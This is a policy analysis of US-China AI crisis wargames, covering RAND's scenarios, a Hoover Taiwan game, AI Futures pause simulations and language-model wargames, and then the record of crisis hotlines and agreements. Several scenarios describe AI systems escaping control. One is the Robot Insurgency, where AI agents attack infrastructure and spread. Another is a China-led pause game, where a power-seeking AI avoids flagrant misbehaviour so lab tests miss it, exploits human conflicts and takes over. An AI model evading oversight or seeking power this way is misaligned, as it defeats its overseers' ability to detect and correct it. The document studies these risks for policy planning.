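*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to an open race. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already reached what it considers AGI and asks the US government for support.

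Players given the same facts disagreed about what to do. Those who worried most about the dangers of AI itself leaned towards an understanding with China, even if it meant losing some of the United States' advantage, while those more worried about falling behind wanted to obstruct China's programme or speed up America's. Players often suggested investing more and relaxing energy regulations, and some looked for ways to give American laboratories access to classified data.

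Players who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that could destabilise relations with China. The repeated game predicts this, because restraint is harder to sustain when a government expects to gain more from a secret lead.

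Both turns depended on claims that the players could not check. China's 12-month deadline might have been unrealistic, and the American company had an obvious incentive to say it had reached AGI, since it was asking for public money. Players wanted the government to be able to judge such claims quickly. Without that ability, Washington could risk a conflict to stop a Chinese programme that was going to fail anyway.

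Another scenario, Cyber Surprise, gives China a lead in a single field. RAND ran it six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior officials. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's summary of RAND's report, China in this scenario has built an AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs weaknesses in software. As the system starts work, American spies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks.

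Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies. Other attacks disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but does not prove it. An AI system might have escaped its operators' control, or a third party might be exploiting the confusion.

Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a permanent shift in the balance of power. They were willing to risk retaliation even though they knew little about what the Chinese system could do or how close American models were to matching it.

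China's first move in this scenario, repairing its own software, is defensive and harms nobody. But it would deprive the United States of a source of intelligence and a possible weapon, giving American officials a reason to act quickly. In the hospital example, Chinese officials were similarly alarmed when Washington disconnected its military networks. This is a problem for advocates of modest safeguards, who often assume that each country can improve its cyber defences without worrying the other.

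RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) describes seven games in which China spreads propaganda about job losses and AI safety in the United States, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, academics and law students, struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. Their difficulty is useful evidence about American crisis planning, but the games are not evidence of Chinese intentions because RAND wrote the attacks into the scenarios.

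### When an AI system may be to blame

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the same players first faced an unknown attacker and then an out-of-control AI. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the fourth run, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

A huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. In the first turn, nobody knows who is responsible, and the players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they suspected:

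- **China.** Players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** They wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- **A rogue AI.** They wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

The first and third responses are very hard to combine. If American forces moved towards Taiwan, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe that Washington also wanted help against an escaped AI. Players looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But fear of another attack made them more willing to act aggressively before they knew who was responsible.

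In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack by themselves and were spreading around the world. All four groups now thought cooperation with China was vital. They wished the two governments had set up a back channel beforehand, so that officials would already be familiar with the danger. The new incident channel could serve that purpose if it starts working.

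The players chose to cooperate because an AI spreading through everyone's networks endangered both the United States and China, and neither could stop it alone. They still did not trust Beijing, and Smith and colleagues report that they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. Their willingness to cooperate without trust supports the argument for safeguards based on shared interest, at least on the American side.

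The result depends heavily on RAND confirming in the second turn that an AI acted alone. In a real crisis, investigators might disagree about that for months. American officials would also need to persuade China's leaders, who might suspect that Washington was blaming a machine to avoid responsibility. The exercise can't test that conversation, because nobody plays the Chinese leaders.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a shorter exercise in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. Participants played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that opens with unclear intelligence suggesting that a leading AI laboratory may have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference follow,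 and then a report that China may have discovered AGI.

The teams argued about how to verify the intelligence, contain the danger and respond in proportion. The institute's account omits their decisions, so it is not evidence of whether they would have cooperated or attacked. Before the game, the organisers had introduced participants to their own research on AI risks, which may have made the participants more alert to loss of control. The institute concluded that existing methods of crisis response may not cope with events this fast and ambiguous. One participant, Peter Huang, said that no plan existed for any of the contingencies and that writing a comprehensive one seemed impossible.

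### Playing China's generals

In the autumn of 2025, Jacquelyn Schneider's wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution ran a game in Washington in which Americans played Chinese military leaders. Keating (2026) took part and described the game for the news site Vox in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. His group played vice-chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and had to advise Xi. The other players in the group were congressional-style policy staff and China specialists from both American parties.

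The game concerns a military crisis in which one side has a new AI system but no one is close to AGI. In May 2026 the United States announces new missiles for Taiwan. China responds with large exercises, and Washington sends an aircraft carrier with Australian and Japanese forces. After a Chinese militia vessel fires on an American helicopter, the Chinese naval commander asks to switch on an AI system that can coordinate the defences of every ship in the area and fire at threats.

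The system had been 95 percent accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. If that meant each decision had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 decisions would be about 64 percent. But waiting for a human to decide could take too long to save a ship. Keating's group switched the system on and required a human to give the final order to fire.

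A few days later, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing several people on board. The malfunction was part of the script, so the group's caution could not prevent it. Americans demanded retaliation, and Chinese intelligence reported that Trump was close to an alliance with Taiwan and might station troops there.

Keating reports that all the groups in the game had chosen to keep a human in control, and that none changed its mind as the crisis got worse. This fits the human-control commitments that both governments have endorsed. It is weaker evidence of how China's actual generals would behave, because they may have more confidence in their own systems or face more pressure from above. The game also shows that such commitments provide limited reassurance, since the US government saw only that a Chinese weapon had fired on its ship and killed Americans, not that the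 Chinese side had been careful.

### Two attempts at a pause

The AI Futures Project, which published Plan A, also runs simulations. One participant has compared two of them, one in which the United States led an attempt to pause AI and one in which China did. The comparison is based on a single run of each, and the participant did not reveal their own role or who else took part.

In the American-led game, the US president was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the player expects a real president to be. The president sought an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause succeeded, and humans easily kept control.

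The other game gave those qualities to China's leaders, who considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. Everyone else, including the leading laboratories and Europe, behaved roughly as the players thought they would in reality. China tried to negotiate a pause but failed, and the AI systems took over.

The player's explanation is that the two governments had very different alternatives to an agreement. If China refused the American proposal, the United States could continue the race and probably win it, accepting some risk that AI would escape human control. China was therefore willing to accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal, even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose Washington.

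When the United States led, China had no comparable threat to make. It could take more care over safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, but it had nothing to offer a United States that did not fear losing control. If China had paused without an agreement, the United States would only have moved further ahead.

This result gives some support to McGuire's view that a larger American lead would make Beijing more willing to accept limits. But that conclusion depends on the players' ideas of how Chinese leaders think. Tong Zhao's account of the unequal treaties suggests that real Chinese officials might refuse terms that seemed reasonable to the people playing those officials.

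Other differences may also explain the outcome. The China-led game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to negotiate. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. An earlier and bolder push for a deal, perhaps including an offer on trade or Taiwan, might have worked, though the player did not mention such an offer in their account.

Luck also affected the outcome of the China-led game. Another player controlled the AI systems and drew their goals from a range that included good, bad and mixed ones. The resulting AI sought power but followed some ethical rules. American laboratories did not notice that it was seeking power because their tests looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which it would have avoided. It then used conflicts between people to advance its aims. If the player had drawn better goals, the same failed negotiations might not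 have ended in disaster.

At one point in the simulation, conventional missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres. This made Taiwan more important, because its new chips were now larger relative to the computing power that remained. For example, if Taiwan's factories added 2 percent to the world's computing power each month and the strikes destroyed half of the total, the same output would add 4 percent. An attack meant to slow the race could therefore make both sides more determined to control the island.

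### What preceded agreement and escalation

The designers of these games scripted much of what happened. The table separates the main events they wrote into each scenario from what the players then did.

| Simulation | Written into the scenario | Players' response |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | A 12-month Chinese AGI programme and an American company's claim to have reached AGI | Some leaned towards an understanding with China, others towards racing or obstruction |
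| Cyber Surprise | A Chinese lead in cyber AI and attacks of uncertain origin | Many favoured sabotage or using access to Chinese networks before losing it |
| Robot Insurgency | A deadly cyberattack and, a week later, confirmation that rogue AI caused it | Preparing for war if China was guilty, cooperating with it against a rogue AI |
| Hoover game | A crisis over Taiwan and an AI weapon that misfires | Every group kept a human in control |
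| AI Futures, US-led | A worried and capable American president | Enough support for a pause to succeed |
| AI Futures, China-led | Worried and capable Chinese leaders, with the United States ahead | No agreement |

The clearest recurring condition for cooperation is a belief that AI is dangerous. In Two Moonshots, players who believed this wanted an understanding with China, while those who didn't wanted to race. In Robot Insurgency, all four groups turned towards cooperation once they had proof that an AI was attacking everyone. The China-led pause suggests that one government's fear is not enough if the stronger government does not share it.

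Visible accidents had mixed effects. In Robot Insurgency, an accident encouraged cooperation because the players knew that no government was responsible. In the Hoover game, the misfiring weapon belonged to China, and the designers expected Americans to want revenge. An accident can also make others want the weapon involved. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* covers ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-designed virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND wrote the race into the scenario, but it is a plausible reaction to a disaster that shows what AI can do.

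The evidence that a capable leader matters is much weaker. Both AI Futures games gave one government competent leaders, and neither tested careless leaders for comparison. If anything, the China-led game suggests that competence helps little without leverage. The American-led game had both, so its success cannot show which mattered more.

Players leaned towards escalation when they thought they had little time to stop a rival from gaining a permanent lead. This happened in Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise. In Intelligence Rising, its developers report, governments that saw themselves falling behind behaved similarly. James Acton, a nuclear expert at Carnegie, applies the same logic to a war over Taiwan. He told Keating that if better AI were about to give the United States a quick victory, China would feel pressure to use nuclear weapons immediately.

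Uncertainty about who was responsible could make a crisis worse, but it did not have to. Players in Robot Insurgency took it as a reason to look for precautions that would help regardless of the answer, whereas many in Cyber Surprise were ready to act against China without proof. One likely reason is that players in Cyber Surprise faced a loss they could still prevent. If so, a warning through the incident channel would help most before officials believed they were about to lose their last chance to act.

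## How well simulations predict what governments would do

In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, the players who wanted to sabotage China's AI could not start a war by recommending it, but a president who took the same advice could. A simulation can show that experienced people, given certain facts, may distrust a rival enough to want to attack it, but it is much harder to learn from a game whether a real government would do so. Trust is especially hard to study this way because players who trust a rival wrongly or suspect it needlessly risk only losing the game.

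### Finding possibilities, training and forecasting

In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (2023), Goldblum and Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguish games for teaching, games for exploring a problem, and games for analysis, which collect data to answer a specific question. They complain that people often confuse exploration with analysis.

When a game is used to explore possibilities, a single run can be enough. Thomas Schelling, a pioneer of nuclear strategy, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him, according to Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers*, but an opponent in a game can think of some of them. The idea for the hotline between Washington and Moscow came out of a 1961 game, according to RAND's *A focus on gaming for research*. The players did not have to resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, because officials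 could judge the idea on its merits afterwards. The game with the American aircraft carrier also showed that a withdrawal can look like preparation for an attack, even if it rarely does.

A simulation can prepare participants for a crisis without predicting it accurately. In July 2023, 15 members of Congress worked through a fictional collision between Chinese and Japanese jets over disputed islands. Just after they redirected an American destroyer to calm the crisis, the organisers played them a "secretly recorded" message, possibly fake, in which a Japanese official promised to prosecute the Chinese pilot. The organisers, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, think the members are now better prepared to de-escalate such a crisis. The practice could also help them in a quite different crisis, though it could mislead them if the fictional China behaved unlike the real one.

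To forecast what governments would do, a simulation needs players who respond roughly as real leaders would and a scenario that includes whatever would sway those leaders. The best evidence that role-play can meet this standard comes from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green. His *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) tested three ways of predicting how six real disputes had ended, including a nurses' strike, a fight over revenue between American football players and team owners, and an investment decision at British Steel. People who acted out the parties' roles reached the real decision 64 percent of the time. Game theorists predicted it 37 percent of the time, and people using only their own judgement 28 percent.

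Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, repeated the test with eight disputes, including three of a type that game theorists preferred. The role-players, all students, were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the game theorists and 32 percent for unaided judgement.

These results suggest that role-play can help predict decisions. But more than a third of the role-plays ended in a different decision from the real one, so a single game would be a poor guide even to a pay dispute. None of the six disputes in the first study was between states. Nurses and their managers are subject to the same law and can take each other to court, but no court can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI.

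Specialists disagree about whether games should try to predict. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2021), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, advise designers to aim for "realism, not prediction". Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, replies that a game which reveals why people act should also help predict what they will do. She would not trust a single game, but thinks a well-designed experiment, repeated many times, could support predictions about what is probable. Hardly any of the games about AI meet that condition.

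### What weakens a forecast

Large games are too expensive to repeat often. Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise, took two years to prepare, cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 people, according to the Harvard Political Review. Smaller games are cheaper, but the comparison of an American-led and a Chinese-led pause on AI still relied on one run of each. Even unanimous results can be misleading when few groups have played. If one group in four would let an AI weapon fire without human approval, there would still be a 6 percent chance that all ten groups in a study kept a human in control.

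Repeating a war game is of limited use without a comparison group. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wished they had a back channel to Beijing, but since no group had one, the exercise could not show whether one would have changed their decisions. Goldblum and Reddie helped build SIGNAL, a game that avoids this problem because the researchers can give some players low-yield nuclear weapons, withhold them from others and keep everything else the same. The researchers found some support for the theory that such weapons make nuclear use more likely.

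No game can reproduce the fear of losing a city, and Tecott calls it a leap to assume that players think as policymakers would under such stress. It is also unclear whether games overstate or understate the risk of escalation. In games described in the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Why Peace Games?*, the American and Chinese sides quickly saw malice in everything the other proposed. The institute infers that real officials, who may have less experience than the players, would be even more suspicious. They might be, but officials also have a stronger reason to avoid war, and League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, note that games push players towards action in a way that real life does not.

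The scenario can also settle the outcome in advance, as when RAND wrote a race for biological weapons into its pandemic exercise. During play, the control team can settle it by deciding the results of moves. Tecott warns that the people making these decisions, often in a hurry and out of sight, sometimes steer a game toward the outcome they want.

A simulation's result is more convincing when it goes against the simulation's design. In October 2021, the U.S. Institute of Peace and two partners ran a virtual game on Korea whose assumptions favoured a peace settlement. The American and North Korean teams stalled anyway, because each worried more about what it could lose than what it could gain and waited for the other to move first.

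Games about AI have a further weakness when none of the players understands the technology. Most participants in Track 2 dialogues on AI have been foreign-policy and military specialists, according to China-US Focus. In a game about inspections, an American team without an engineer might mistake an ordinary software fault for cheating, or accept an excuse that an engineer would reject. The results would then reflect the players' ignorance of the technology as well as their distrust.

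Secrecy makes it hard to know how typical any published result is. Jacquelyn Schneider told the Hoover Institution that she had to publish the design and data of her academic games so that others could repeat them, whereas the Defense Department generally does not publish its own. Published results from discreet Track 2 groups are hard to judge for the same reason.

Finally, people who agree to play may differ from people who govern. An official who refuses to meet the other side will never appear in a joint simulation, but may well advise the president in a crisis. The members of Congress in the 2023 game had volunteered, and the organisers say this rules out sweeping conclusions. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's games in the 1950s, contrasts mathematicians who were quick to launch nuclear weapons with social scientists who held back, which suggests that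 the choice of players can matter a great deal.

### Kimmel's poll of negotiators and Track 2 participants

The same kind of selection may affect what experts say about the prospects for talks. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and fellow at the research organisation GovAI, polled two groups shortly before the September 2026 summit. The first was made up of seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the second of six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety.

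Both groups rated 12 possible subjects for an official dialogue on AI safety from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress, given the many ways such talks fail. Value meant the subject's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some of the subjects from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) and the rest from coverage of the planned dialogue. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues had looked for the subjects with the best chance of progress.

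The former negotiators and the Track 2 group broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former negotiators rated only two subjects above 50 percent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, which people in both countries use. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every subject and considered the subjects more urgent.

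Four subjects did best on feasibility and value combined:

- the use of AI to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel suggests starting with the first three, because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align.

The samples are too small for the exact ranking to matter much. If one of the seven negotiators had scored a subject 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points, perhaps enough to put another subject above the cutoff. Kimmel also recruited the negotiators through his own professional contacts, and the Track 2 group through contacts and referrals, so members of each group may think alike. He reports no separate group of Chinese officials, whose views would matter just as much for feasibility.

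The Track 2 group may have been more hopeful because people who consider talks with Beijing pointless are unlikely to take part. But the group may also know something the negotiators don't. Track 2 meetings can explore a subject before governments have settled their positions, according to Hass and Edelman's podcast. Some negotiators may also have last dealt with Chinese officials before Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

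Selection explains the answers somewhat better than new information from meetings does. New information should raise hopes most on the particular subjects where Chinese officials had changed their positions, but this group was more hopeful on almost every subject. Learning about Beijing's positions also wouldn't explain why its members found the subjects more urgent. Their work on AI safety might explain it, since they know more about the dangers, but many of them probably chose that work because they were already worried.

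The negotiators are biased too, because they have watched talks collapse over matters unrelated to the agenda. But Kimmel asked about government talks, which they know first-hand, so their low estimates deserve more weight on that question. The Track 2 group may judge better which technical subjects are ready for discussion. Neither group's confidence should count for much, because in a study of expert forecasts of conflicts, reported in Innovations Report's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time and low-confidence ones 41 percent.

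### Games played by language models

Because human players are expensive, researchers have tried replacing them with language models, which can play hundreds of games in the time a human team needs for one. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early comparison of the two, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It put 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, through a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The teams advised the American president on how to use a new AI weapon, then learned that it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction, and only China's reaction had a measurable effect on the experts' choices.

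Three OpenAI models then simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human players did. GPT-4 matched the humans on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were worse imitators. The simulated players discussed their options in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so such simulations are unlikely to capture the differences between one president and another.

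In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) instead found GPT-4 less aggressive than the human team in a December 2023 game at George Mason University, based on a scenario from the same Hoover programme. Americans playing China attacked Taiwan's outlying islands when facing GPT-4 but backed down against the humans. The exercise was run only once, and the organisers had not fully separated the China team from the human team's discussions.

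It is still unclear whether newer models can predict what governments would do. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could contradict the announcement. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. No model withdrew or made a concession, though some reduced the level of violence.

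League and Dawson expected similar escalation but did not find it at first. Their AI players found ways out of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players turned to nuclear war only when the researchers told the side with the new weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes more from the goals written into a game than from any tendency in the models. But their models also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson ran each version too few times to tell which difference mattered.

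In the largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models for single decisions in 151 scenarios, including 25 on whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement. They varied the decision-maker's country, posed every question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases.

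Two models from Chinese companies behaved differently. ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 percent of its answers and GLM in 23 percent. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave, let alone to how that country's leaders would. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. That may reflect sensible strategy for a weak state, or what people have written about North Korea.

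Runs like these are useful for testing a game before people play it. A designer can discover that one rule always produces a war, or that players read an instruction in two ways, and easily fix the scenario. The runs are also direct evidence about how AI advisers behave, which matters if officials start to consult them in a crisis. But a model told to act as Xi Jinping draws on text about Chinese leaders, without Xi's secret intelligence, his rivals in the Party or a country to lose. More runs give a more precise estimate of the model's behaviour but no further evidence about Xi's. Payne says AI simulations are valuable only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning, and no leader has yet faced the kind of AI crisis needed for that comparison.

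### A more informative test

A better experiment would be a joint simulation, with the two teams in separate rooms and an engineer on each. In the scenario, the two governments have agreed to limit the training of AI models. In each round, which represents three months, a team secretly decides whether to comply or cheat, and then the teams can exchange messages. The organisers would randomly assign each game to one of three versions:

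| Version | What a team learns about the other's conduct |
|---|---|
| No inspection | Only what the other team says |
| Slow inspection | Any cheating comes to light after four rounds |
| Fast inspection | Any cheating comes to light after one round |

In every version, an honest team's records would occasionally look suspicious by chance. Payne's games similarly sometimes replaced a model's move at random with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident. Before each round, each team would privately record how likely it thought the other was to be cheating. The organisers could compare these estimates with the truth to see whether faster inspection made teams more trusting, more accurate or merely quicker to accuse.

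The experiment would need many runs. If agreements survived in 40 percent of games without inspection and 80 percent with fast inspection, the organisers would need 20 to 25 games of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 50 and 70 percent, they would need more than 90 of each. Even 25 games of each version would require 150 teams, about three times as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited. Students could play most of the games, and Green's results lend some support to using them. Former officials could play a smaller number to check whether they behave differently.

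Parts of this design have precedents. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND simulation designed so that researchers could change important variables and run it again. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020) was part of a series that researchers ran around the world to compare how people from different countries behave in a crisis. The new experiment could add games in which Americans play both sides and others in which Chinese players do. If American students playing China cheated twice as often as Chinese students did, that would be a reason to give less weight to the many games about Beijing played only by Americans.

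Organisers should invite both opponents and supporters of talks, and commit beforehand to publishing the rules and every move without the players' names. Chinese participants would probably still need their institutions' approval, and some might play the way they thought Beijing would want, though anonymity would make that less likely.

Before the first game, sceptics and supporters of an agreement would publicly register their predictions, so that neither could later claim to have expected an unwelcome result. Someone who thinks Beijing would exploit any deal might predict that Chinese teams cheat about as often under fast inspection as under none. A supporter of verified limits should expect much less cheating under fast inspection.

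Organisers could test whether such games forecast real events by having teams play out the next official AI talks before they happen. They would record whether the teams agreed on, say, a definition of an AI incident, and ask former negotiators and Track 2 participants like those in Kimmel's poll for their own forecasts. One correct forecast could be luck, but after a dozen rounds of talks the organisers could tell whether the players had done better than the experts.

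## Whether safeguards would survive a political crisis

American and Chinese officials have been through several real crises. How they handled their talks, hotlines and promises during those crises is better evidence of whether an AI safeguard would last than any simulation, in which players face one invented crisis. Most of that record is discouraging. Yet Washington and Moscow kept two modest agreements working for decades, although they trusted each other no more than Washington and Beijing do.

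### Talks that China suspended over Taiwan

On 5 August 2022, days after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cancelled military talks with the United States on defence policy and safety at sea, as well as talks between theatre commanders. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). A Defence Ministry spokesman called the measures a "necessary warning", China Daily reported. Cancelling meetings let Beijing show its anger without using force or hurting its own trade.

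The defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, 17 months after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and only once Biden and Xi had agreed to restore military contacts, according to the U.S. Air Force's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. The maritime group met that April for the first time since December 2021, The Washington Times (2024) reported, so it had already gone about eight months without meeting when Pelosi visited. Climate talks resumed sooner, after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022.

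Both China and the United States have suspended military or arms control contacts over political disputes. The PLA suspended military exchanges after American arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and January 2010, according to Kan's (2014) report for Congress, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks for the same reason, according to a translator's note in Thomas' *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. Washington broke off military contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989.

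### Calls that China did not take

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Senior American officials tried to reach Beijing and at first got no response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). Karson and Koh write that calls on the hotline between the two capitals went unanswered, as they had after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

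The turning point seems to have been a letter that Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote to Vice-Premier Qian Qichen on 4 April and sent through the Chinese ambassador. Qian had met Powell and President George W. Bush in Washington less than two weeks earlier. Contact through the embassy with someone Powell had recently met worked better than the hotline.

After the crew came home, Washington cut back military contacts with China. A Pentagon memo outlined a complete suspension, but the White House objected, so Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld decided case by case which contacts to allow. Regular defence talks did not resume until late 2002, according to Kan.

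In 2007, the two militaries agreed to set up their own telephone link. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Kimmel writes that the PLA did not connect the call. The Pentagon said China had declined it, CNN (2023) reported, and a Chinese military spokesman confirmed this, saying the shooting had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to The Washington Times (2023). A crisis line will not work in most crises if officials answer it only when the atmosphere is good.

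It's unclear whether China formally closed the line. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says Beijing suspended it after Pelosi's visit, but the ministry's list of countermeasures does not mention it, and Karson and Koh write that China left it dormant. An AI incident channel could fail the same way, with neither government announcing that it had closed.

### The 2015 promise on cyber theft

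During a state visit in September 2015, Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying.

China may have partly kept this promise for two or three years. In 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen from dozens a month in 2013 to fewer than ten. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so it had other causes as well. American prosecutors had charged five PLA officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two more Chinese men over a long hacking campaign, and American officials said China had broken the promise, which Beijing denied.

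Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and thinks its main flaw was that neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". A hacker who copies a jet engine design breaks the agreement if the copy is for a Chinese manufacturer but not if it is for China's air force, even though the stolen file is the same. An AI agreement that banned deliberate attacks but excused accidents would have the same flaw.

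The 2014 charges also led China to suspend a joint working group on cyber issues. China could likewise suspend an AI dialogue if American prosecutors charged Chinese engineers with copying American models.

### Two Cold War agreements that lasted

Lawfare recounts that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to give his telegrams to a Western Union messenger and hope he delivered them without delay. The hotline set up in 1963 replaced this arrangement with a teleprinter link, which operators tested every hour by sending each other harmless passages of text.

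In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Unlike the American team that moved its carrier in the joint simulation, Johnson explained the move before the other side had to guess its purpose.

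The hotline also stayed open after one side accused the other of using it dishonestly. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Jimmy Carter used it to protest and then said publicly that Leonid Brezhnev's reply was false. In 1987 the two governments added centres for reducing nuclear risk, which began handling cyber incidents in 2013. President Barack Obama used this system in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks.

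The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships and requires captains to signal their intentions. It doesn't limit either navy's size or where it may sail. Naval officers met every year to review each other's complaints in private, and the agreement renews every three years unless one side withdraws.

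The naval reviews continued even after the United States responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan with a grain embargo and an Olympic boycott, and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The rules did not prevent every collision. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

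The nearest U.S.-China equivalent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use it as their model for an AI dialogue and argue that the two countries can sustain talks when they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both see some value in the talks. The maritime group was still meeting in 2026. It met in Honolulu in May, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026), and in Shanghai in November, where officers agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times.

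But the maritime talks were already regular and narrow in 2022, and China still cancelled them. The Soviet case differed mainly because the two sides shared the danger more evenly. American and Soviet ships shadowed each other all over the world, so officers in both navies could expect to face the risk themselves. Most American and Chinese forces meet near China's coast, where Beijing objects to American patrols and may not mind if they become riskier, so it may have less to lose by cancelling talks. Kan reports a related criticism, that American officials value military contacts so highly that they give the PLA leverage.

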